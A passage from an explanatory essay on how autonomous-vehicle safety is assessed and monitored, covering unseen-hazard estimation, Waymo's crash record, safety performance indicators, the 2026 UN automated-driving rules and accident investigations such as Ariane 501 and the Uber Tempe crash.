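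The estimate needs no list of hazards in advance, but analysts have to decide what counts as a kind. If they replace "cyclist at night" with separate entries for every type of bicycle, many more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate can also be too low. If 50 taxis meet the same broken traffic light in one evening, the log will contain 50 events of one kind, although a single fault caused them all.

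Good-Turing also gives no upper bound on the severity of new events. Suppose a fleet has one triggering event per 1,000 miles. If 1.2% of these events are new, the fleet meets a new one about every 83,000 miles. For new events alone to cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, no more than about 1 in 1,100 of them can be fatal. The 10,000 recorded events don't show whether the new ones meet this limit. The new events could all involve unusual litter, or some could involve an overturned lorry that the software mistakes for an empty road.

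Developers often hope to find problems by driving, fix them, and repeat until few remain. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this works if most of the risk comes from a moderate number of problems, but may fail if it comes from a vast number of very rare ones (a heavy tail).

Suppose two fleets each have one dangerous surprise per million miles. Fleet A's surprises come in 10 kinds, each occurring once per 10 million miles. Fleet B's come in 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Both fleets drive 100 million miles, and engineers fix each kind the first time they see it, without breaking anything else. Fleet A has almost certainly encountered all 10 kinds, so nearly all its risk is gone. Fleet B has encountered about 100 kinds and still has 99.9% of its risk. Fleet B would have to drive about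 69 billion miles to halve that risk.

Good-Turing estimation can help distinguish these cases, because nearly all of fleet B's surprises would be of kinds seen only once. To make fleet B safe, the engineers would still need a change that deals with thousands of kinds at once, such as slowing down whenever the software is unsure what it sees, though this fails if the software is confident and wrong.

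Nobody has measured whether the fatal risks of autonomous cars are more like A's or B's, since this would require data from many fatal accidents. The heavy tail is a reason not to assume that fixing the problems met so far will be enough, but it is not evidence that a fleet with a low injury rate is dangerous.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to Kalra and Paddock's distance. Waymo publishes a comparison of its taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison uses human crash rates from police records, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most.

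| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the human rates were known exactly, so they reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts. But the human rates are uncertain too. For example, Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

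Another objection is that the average driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, which matters when asking whether Waymo drives better than a careful person. But to match Waymo's record, a careful person would need an injury-crash rate of about 18% of the average. Insurance claims allow a tougher comparison, with drivers of recent cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest generation of cars.

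*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers used crash reports to count only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. It also had 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

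The results by city agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found a 35% reduction, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. IIHS also found a rate 4% above the human one in Austin, where there was little data. The two studies used different outcomes and periods, so both could be right, but any figure for a single city calls for caution.

Waymo's taxis also spend much of their time on slow streets. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. Low speeds probably make the crashes less severe. A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, which is surprising for a car with lidar and radar, but this does not necessarily mean that Waymo's crash rate in the dark was higher.

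Critics have also challenged the comparison for serious injuries. A report by Hunter College's transport research programme and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes points out that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. A count of three incidents is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark for a taxi service, but this result does not show whether Waymo is better or worse.

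The mixture of crashes has changed too. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the human ones. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) studies such shares for every company that reports driverless crashes to the US government. This method doesn't need mileage data, which most companies don't publish, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do. A type of crash can take up a larger share just because other types have become rarer.

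Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the taxi, because police records do not count an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. The rule applies equally to Waymo and human drivers, but it makes the comparison a poor measure of residual risk. If a bus driver brakes hard for a Waymo taxi and stops in time, any passengers who fall will not appear in the comparison.

### Which severities the data can settle

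The data now establish that Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on surface streets in these five cities. The evidence on serious injuries is nearly as strong. It rests on only three crashes, but even the unfavourable end of the interval is an 85% reduction, and no plausible correction to the human rate would eliminate that reduction.

Waymo has driven too few miles to establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the American average, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over 271.3 million miles, so even with no deaths, Waymo could only just claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo accepts this and does not yet compare fatal crashes separately. A company would need to drive about 13 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement on the human death rate.

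A 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a large reduction in deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both serious injuries and deaths. But this assumes that the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for human drivers and software. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but they cannot include a kind that only software would cause.

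Freeways, snow and catastrophes are also gaps in the data. Waymo has too few freeway miles to include, and its current cities get little or no snow. A single event that killed dozens of people could account for most of the total risk, but could easily not happen in the first billion miles.

### Whether the next miles resemble the last

All these calculations assume that future driving will resemble the sample, but the operator keeps changing the software. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can greatly alter its behaviour, so an earlier version's record may not represent the current one. A strict assessor would restart the count after each update. Waymo reported driving 4 million miles a week when it published its results for 170 million miles. At that rate, a version would have to stay in service for 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles.

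Waymo instead combines the miles from all software versions, because dividing them would leave too few for each. Researchers have long treated other safety technology this way, and the approach is reasonable for estimating how much the programme has improved safety so far. It gives weaker support for claims about the current release. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles, it would add about 7 crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.5%.

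The results have been steady, which is somewhat reassuring. The reduction in injury crashes was 80% in the study of the first 7.1 million miles, and 82% in the updates at 170, 220 and 271 million. For serious injuries, the reduction was 92% at 170 million miles, 94% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 95% at 271 million. The 92% and 95% figures each correspond to about three crashes, which suggests that the latest 100 million miles added few or none, when human drivers would have had about 21. (Late police reports could still change this, because Waymo leaves out such cases until it has the report.) If a software update had made the taxis much more dangerous for long, it would probably show in these numbers.

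Expanding to new cities also tests the assumption. Across the five cities, Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Waymo's rate has therefore carried over from city to city fairly well, and better than the percentage reduction has. This supports expanding to another warm American city with similar roads, but it is much weaker support for expanding to a snowy city or to freeways.

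In a large fleet, cars with the same software can fail together, and driving more miles will not necessarily reveal that risk. Suppose that a citywide power cut stops the whole fleet once every five years on average, and that ten people die each time because the cars block ambulances. That is two deaths per year, or about 1 per 100 million miles if the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, which is close to the rate for human drivers. In two years the fleet would drive over 400 million miles, more than Kalra and Paddock's distance. The chance of seeing no deaths in that time would be about 2% if the deaths were independent, but it is 67% because they come ten at a time.

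The fleet would probably pass the test because the formula assumes independence. Driving more miles in the same two years would not help much, since the operator needs to observe more power cuts. The operator could simulate a power cut or arrange a drill, but somebody would first have to think of power cuts, which the statistical approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

ISO 21448 therefore requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles in service and to check whether their estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. Waymo can use data from its fleet to check such an estimate for injuries within months. Checking one for deaths would take years, and the evidence would be actual deaths, so an operator has good reason to monitor the assumptions behind the estimate as well.

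## Treating every omission as an assumption to be monitored

Engineers who take this approach record every omission from the safety model as an assumption, choose something measurable that would show the assumption failing, and keep measuring it for as long as the system is in service. They may leave a factor out because it adds little to the risk, because a proof covers it, or because the system will stay away from it. They keep monitoring because any of these reasons could be wrong or stop being true.

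According to the *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) by HORIBA MIRA, a British engineering consultancy, the operator collects data in service to validate the assumptions in the safety case and find out what needs fixing. The consultancy also distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the designers intended, from the "target operating domain", the conditions in which the vehicle actually drives. An omission causes trouble when the vehicle encounters something on the road that the designers left out.

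A run-time check inside one vehicle can react within a fraction of a second. Monitoring a fleet is much slower, but unlike a run-time check, it can lead the engineers to change the model.

### No pedestrians on this motorway

Suppose a company runs driverless lorries on a fenced motorway where the law bans pedestrians. UN Regulation 157 makes car makers plan for a pedestrian on such a road anyway, but these engineers leave pedestrians out of their model. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

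The engineers decide that the omission may cause at most one death per 5 billion kilometres. The lorries brake for any large obstacle, whatever it is, so the engineers estimate that only 1 in 50 encounters with a person on the carriageway would be fatal. The limit on deaths then becomes a limit on encounters:

$$50 \times \frac{1}{5 \text{ billion km}} = \frac{1}{100 \text{ million km}}.$$

The fleet drives 20 million kilometres a month, so it should have about one encounter every five months. The engineers now write down the whole assumption, along with a defeater, a stated reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or its evidence insufficient.

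| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The lorries encounter a person on the carriageway no more than once per 100 million km |
| Defeater | People get out of broken-down cars, and the fence may have holes |
| Indicator | Encounters per month, from the lorries' recordings and from police reports |
| Threshold | Two encounters in one month |
| Response | The lorries leave that stretch the same day, and return only after engineers have put pedestrians back into the model and tested the result |

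The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and late ones. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the fleet averages 0.2 encounters a month, and the chance of two or more in a given month is

$$1 - e^{-0.2}(1 + 0.2) \approx 1.8\%.$$

If people are on the road ten times as often as assumed, the average is 2 and the chance of an alarm is 59% a month. The company would get its alarm within two months on average, and the lorries would cause about 0.07 deaths in that time. Waiting for a death instead would take 25 months on average.

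The calculation depends on the lorries recognising people. Because the engineers left pedestrians out, the lorries' software may well log a person as debris. If it misses half of them, an alarm takes nearly four months instead of two, which is why the engineers also use police reports. That 1 in 50 encounters is fatal is also an assumption, and it needs its own indicator, such as how much room the lorry had left when it stopped. If 1 in 5 encounters at night is fatal, the limit on night-time encounters has to be ten times stricter.

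The engineers should also decide on the response before anything happens. After two encounters, a manager with deliveries to make can always argue that both were flukes, and will sometimes be right. If the company has 40 omissions with thresholds like this one, it will have at least one false alarm in about half of all months. It can raise the thresholds, but then it will notice real failures later. Leaving a factor out under this approach therefore means that somebody has to keep paying for investigations.

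### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a 2020 American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. Koopman and Wagner (2020) explain in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that these indicators are operational metrics tied directly to the safety case. This tie distinguishes them from the other numbers a company collects. A count of hard braking, for example, becomes a safety performance indicator only when someone states which safety claim would be in doubt if the count rose.

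Leading indicators, such as the number of people on the motorway, give warning of harm before it happens, while lagging indicators, such as the number of people the lorries have killed, count it afterwards. Koopman and Wagner particularly emphasise near misses, and point out that airlines fix problems after near misses and breakdowns in procedure without waiting for a crash. They also suggest tracking ratios, such as near misses in road tests to accidents that a safety driver had to prevent.

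*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) recommends combining UL 4600 with a newer ISO document on automated driving, because the older car standards are insufficient for vehicles that drive themselves. One of those older standards, ISO 21448, requires monitoring in service. Koopman and Wagner approve of that requirement but think the developer's monitoring plan should also be part of the decision to release the car.

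### Positive trust balance

A common test for releasing a self-driving car is whether it is safer than a human driver, known in the field as a positive risk balance. Koopman and Wagner argue that a developer can rarely know on the day of release whether a car passes. The developer can remove that uncertainty only by putting many cars on the road, which is hard to justify while the uncertainty remains.

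They illustrate the problem with a large test programme: 10 billion miles in simulation, 100 million miles of recorded driving to give the simulator realistic situations, and 10 million miles of road tests to check it. A kind of event that occurs once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there are 50 such kinds, about 18 will be missing from the recordings, and together those 18 will occur about once every 5.4 million miles. If one in ten of these events is fatal, the cars will kill somebody about every 54 million miles, which is about 70% more often than the American human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

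Koopman and Wagner therefore propose a different test, a "positive trust balance", with four parts:

- The developer has tested and analysed the car as far as is practicable, and the evidence supports a reasonable expectation that it will be safe enough.
- The developer has followed established engineering practice, including ISO 26262 for the conventional software.
- After release, the developer will monitor the indicators, investigate every incident and near miss, and fix the causes.
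- The company has a strong safety culture, so that people act on bad news.

Under the test, the developer can be less confident at release, but the car must still be safe enough on the best available estimate. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a company can set low standards because later updates will fix the bugs. They also reject waiting for several fatal crashes before correcting anything.

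Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants no more than 5 injuries per ten million crossings, and the best estimate is 3, but the true figure could be as high as 12. A regulator who insists on high confidence that the limit will be met would refuse to allow deployment. Under a positive trust balance, the operator could start with 100,000 crossings, which a hundred robots can complete in five days. If there are about 100 near misses for every injury, the robots would have about 3 near misses in the trial if the true figure is 3, and about 12 if it is 12. If the operator agrees to stop at 8 near misses, it would stop the trial 91% of the time at the higher injury rate and about 1% of the time at the lower one. Even at the higher rate, the trial would cause only 0.12 injuries on average.

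The result depends on the ratio of 100 to 1, and a hazard that injures people without any near misses would not appear in the count. Koopman and Wagner give no figure for how much uncertainty is too much, so two regulators could apply the same test and disagree. The test is also weak because half of it concerns how a company will behave after it gets permission. A regulator who inspects test results on the day of release cannot tell whether the company will still be paying for its monitoring team in three years. Making permission lapse if the company stops reporting would help.

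### Searching for defeaters

An operator can monitor an assumption only after someone has noticed it. In Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, engineers must look for defeaters, which are reasons their own claims might be false. They must then refute each defeater, change the system or its safety argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt as a residual risk.

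Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0*, list five kinds of step that connect claims to evidence. For the lorries, the steps might look like this:

- Concretion makes an abstract claim specific. "The lorries are safe for pedestrians" becomes "the lorries kill at most one pedestrian per 5 billion kilometres".
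- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one, so the limit on deaths becomes a limit on encounters.
- Calculation supplies the arithmetic for this, including the figure of 1 in 50.
- Decomposition splits a claim into simpler ones, here one for people who leave broken-down cars and another for people who come through the fence.
- Evidence incorporation adds the recordings and police reports.

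This makes it easier to find defeaters, because each step can fail in its own way. "Drivers in dark clothes don't appear in the recordings" is a defeater for the evidence, and "1 in 50 is too low at night" is one for the calculation.

Steps can also have side claims, which justify the reasoning. The decomposition needs the side claim that people reach the carriageway only from cars or through the fence. This is a claim of completeness, and it is false because road workers and police officers also walk on motorways. Assurance 2.0 still needs such claims, but it requires somebody to write them down. A reviewer is much more likely to think of road workers after reading the written claim than after reading a model that leaves out all pedestrians.

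The method aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgment that the system is safe. This is very demanding for a machine on a public street, and whether it is achieved depends largely on what counts as credible. Before the Tallinn crash, few reviewers would have found it credible that a billboard could contribute to a robot running a red light.

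Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, try to make the search more systematic. They divide a car's development into three phases (requirements, verification and validation, and the period after release) and each phase into stages. At each stage, engineers look for claims, evidence and defeaters under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. They enter the results in spreadsheets, from which software can draw the diagrams. The case study applies this method to a car with end-to-end AI, in which a learned system handles the whole task from sensing to driving.

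The headings would probably have helped with the lorries. "Man" suggests drivers who leave their cars, and "measurement" suggests a detector that mistakes people for debris. But Chen and colleagues want their framework to identify a complete set of safety arguments, and the headings cannot ensure that. A team can write something under "environment" at every stage and still leave out the road workers.

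They acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still has difficulties with measuring confidence, managing residual doubts and handling defeaters in practice. Residual doubts seem the most serious of these for an incomplete model, because an engineer can accept forty small doubts, each with a good explanation, and they can add up just as forty small omissions did. Chen and colleagues also observe that teams sometimes write the safety argument to document decisions they have already made. A team that does this with indicators will tend to choose thresholds its fleet already meets.

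### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have taken up much of this approach. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that both require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. The manufacturer must test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, show that its simulators and other test environments are credible, and demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, it must continuously monitor performance and report on it. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data so that authorities can examine them. Earlier European Union rules had added documentation of this kind to physical tests.

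The drafts contained more detail. In its comments on the draft global technical regulation, the American organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes requirements for normal driving, critical situations and failures. The system must also manage the boundaries of its operational design domain safely, if necessary by bringing the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. According to Sidley, any risk that remains after the manufacturer has identified and mitigated the hazards must not be unreasonable.

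The reporting has three tiers. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authorities of critical occurrences, sends short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodically reports broader trends. Sidley notes that manufacturers must also use what they learn to refine the hazards they have identified, which makes the reporting a check on the model. The forum later changed some of the UN Regulation's provisions on fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, so the adopted text may differ from the drafts on those points.

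The rules leave manufacturers a lot to quantify. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the two regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN Regulation 157 specifies reaction times and braking limits for its model driver, but a proposed wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Under this wording, manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, and no approach would be presumed better than another.

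This flexibility has some advantages, because the same rules cover buses, lorries and cars in many countries, and a single number would probably not suit them all well. National differences matter for the lorries because people may walk along motorways much more often in one country than in another, and the proposed wording calls for manufacturers to allow for this. But Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for judging it. One manufacturer might accept an encounter with a pedestrian every 100 million kilometres and another every 10 million, each measuring its fleet against a limit it had chosen itself.

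UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. This is wrong for Regulation 185, and the GTR has no common starting date.

| Document | What happens next | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object | About 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object |
| GTR No. 26 | Each party starts its own process for incorporating it into national rules | On a date that each country sets |
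| Guidance document for both | The forum considers it, with a vote possible in March 2027 | Not before that vote |

The date for Regulation 185 follows from the formal notification that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments. Even then, the regulation will not apply in a country that has objected or given notice that it will not apply it from that date. The June vote established the GTR, but *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, explains that countries may incorporate all or only parts of it. A country that decides it cannot do so must give its reasons in writing.

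The guidance document uses examples to explain the rules, including the rules on ODDs, safety cases and monitoring. It adds no new obligations, according to the May draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026). UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the responsible working party discussed a revised version at its session of 14–18 September 2026 and sent it to the forum for the forum's November session. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for about two months before the forum adopts any official guidance on it.

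The drafting group has also asked permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

### When the first warning is a death

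Critics object that monitoring may reveal a false assumption only when someone is killed. Koopman and Wagner reply that if near misses are much more common than accidents, a developer can gain confidence faster than losses occur by investigating the near misses and correcting their causes, although bad luck is always possible. In the lorry example, encounters with pedestrians are 50 times as common as deaths, but there is still a 1 in 50 chance that the first encounter is fatal.

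The reply is weaker when something changes suddenly. Suppose a software update stops the lorries from braking for people, so that half of all encounters are fatal. The number of people on the motorway stays the same, and the indicator remains below its threshold until somebody dies. Near misses also don't help much with rare events that affect a whole fleet at once, such as a citywide power cut. For hazards like these, the company needs a safeguard that works the first time, such as testing every update or releasing it to a few lorries first.

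### What nobody thought to measure

An indicator for pedestrians does not warn of other hazards. Monitoring can therefore control the risk from deliberate omissions ($R_d$), but the risk from unknown causes ($R_u$) is harder to control. Starship's robots had passed the Tallinn junction thousands of times, but counting collisions there would not have revealed the risk of passengers falling in a bus.

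Defenders can add broad indicators that don't depend on a list of hazards. Consumer Reports wants companies to report whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain (ODD), whether a relevant system had failed, whether the software had asked a person to intervene or had moved to a minimal risk condition, and whether a remote operator had helped. Most of these would detect many kinds of surprise. If calls from the lorries to their remote operators triple on one stretch of road, something is wrong there, even if nobody has identified the cause.

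But several of these signals depend on the software detecting that something is wrong. A robot that mistakes a billboard for a green light would not normally request help. Outside observations are better for this kind of error. For example, an operator could count how often vehicles brake hard near its robots. Hard braking for a robot is a bad sign whatever the consequences, so the count would give some warning of bus passengers falling, even to a team that had never thought of that hazard.

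The reports also need to include the distance driven, as Consumer Reports points out, because crash counts mean little without it. If the lorry company grew tenfold and kept its threshold of two encounters a month, it would get an alarm in 59% of months even if the true rate were exactly at the limit. A company could also hide a worsening record by reporting crashes without saying that its fleet had shrunk.

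### The people on the road

A company that learns from its system in service also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. In the robot trial, the expected harm was only 0.12 injuries even in the worst case, but it would fall on people near the robots, while the operator would get most of the benefit. Koopman and Wagner reply that human drivers also cause losses, some of which a safer car could prevent. This argument is good for a company with a record like Waymo's, but much less convincing for a newcomer that has yet to find out whether its car is safer.

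The size of a trial can be limited, and somebody other than the company can have the power to end it. Consumer Reports worries that without independent assessment a safety case will become a "documentation exercise", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicles are safe enough. The same worry applies to thresholds, because the company that has to withdraw its lorries after two encounters can also most easily raise the limit to three. In Consumer Reports' December 2024 survey, 52% of American adults wanted local governments to keep the power to decide whether and how autonomous vehicles may use local roads, and 21% did not.

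## Accidents in which an omitted factor mattered

People who defend the six rules disagree about whether the factors engineers leave out turn out to be minor. The most detailed evidence comes from accident investigations, which can reveal what a design team left out and sometimes why.

A team may omit a factor from a safety model for a reason that was false from the start, for a reason that was good until the machine or its surroundings changed, or because it never considered the factor. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Checking the team's reasons more carefully will not reveal a factor it never thought of, and even a perfect check on the day of release does not cover later changes.

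### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number that was too large for the software to store.

The rocket had two identical units that measured its orientation and motion, one active and one as a backup. Both ran a program that aligned their sensors before launch. Part of this program converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. During the flight the number exceeded this limit, the conversion failed, and the backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit failed in the same way about a twentieth of a second later and sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The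 computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air broke it apart.

The engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They wanted the unit's computer to use no more than 80% of its capacity, so they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they judged that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

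On the older Ariane 4, which used the same type of unit, the variable that later failed could not reach its limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

The omission was therefore valid until the unit was used on Ariane 5, though this was partly luck, since the board found that nobody had fully analysed which values the variable could take after lift-off. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nothing in the specification contradicted the old judgment. The source code also contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, which made the decision hard for an outside reviewer to find.

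The program also did not need to be running. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but on Ariane 4 it continued for about 40 seconds so that the launch team could restart a late countdown without realigning the sensors, which takes 45 minutes or more. Ariane teams had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

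Several of the six rules could have caught the error. To prove that the conversion was safe, an engineer would have had to state a range for the horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5's planned trajectory lay outside any range that made the proof work. A written operating limit, like those in an ODD, would also have exposed the mismatch, and the board wanted one for every mission-critical device. A realistic test would have caught the error too. The team had planned to use the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models. It reasoned that the units had already passed their own tests and that the test electronics could not imitate their signals precisely enough. The board accepted both points as technically valid but thought it better to give up some precision and test the real units.

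Ariane 4's flight record could not have helped, because none of its flights had followed Ariane 5's trajectory. Monitoring during the flight could not have helped much either. Both units detected the error, but they could respond only by shutting down. That makes sense when a healthy backup can take over, but it was useless here because both units had the same fault.

The board recommended switching the program off after lift-off, adding the trajectory to specifications and tests, and letting sensors send their best estimates after an error. It also told the engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and to give the documents that justify the code as much attention as the code. It wanted reviewers to consider "the substance of arguments" instead of confirming that a check had been done.

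### Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

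| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Classed her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Classed her as an unknown object that was standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Classed her as a vehicle that was standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Predicted that this vehicle would drive along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
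| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classed her as a bicycle that was standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that this bicycle would ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

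The human operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The software predicted paths by assigning goals to objects. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along it, but it had no goal for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from the person's movement if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Whenever it changed her class, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, even though she had been walking across the road for several seconds. The missing goal was therefore only part of the problem, because keeping her earlier positions would have helped even if the software had never classed her correctly.

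Uber had also limited the car's braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a crash required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or required the braking to build up faster than a set limit. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the software did not alert her when the second began.

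Removing the delay alone might not have saved the woman. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19 metres per second. Its braking could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. If it had braked immediately within that limit, it would have reached her position at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 that Uber later adopted, it would have reached her position at about 23 mph. A slower car would also have given her slightly more time to walk out of its path. The earlier failure to predict her path probably mattered more. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software classed her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, in time to avoid her.

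People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for this with motorised dummies. The NTSB does not report any argument by Uber's engineers that it was safe to leave jaywalking out of the path prediction. Jaywalking is best classified as a factor the designers never properly considered, although their colleagues dealt with it at work.

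Uber had also, in effect, left inattentive operators out of its safety argument by assuming that operators would watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked infrequently. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator in the Tempe crash was streaming a video, and looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

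The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Screening by a numerical threshold would have kept jaywalkers in the model if somebody had asked the operators how often they saw any. Monitoring would have exposed both omissions, since every jaywalker and every phone violation was evidence against an assumption. Counting crashes would not have exposed them. Uber's fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in about 18 months. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, and in none did a test car hit a pedestrian. An ODD could not have excluded jaywalkers from city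 streets, but it could have limited the car to a speed at which a late reaction would do less harm.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, brake without the one-second delay, and brake hard even if that would only make a crash less severe. It also kept Volvo's own braking system switched on, went back to putting two people in each car, and resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

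### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the lane of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then hit her. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the event from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

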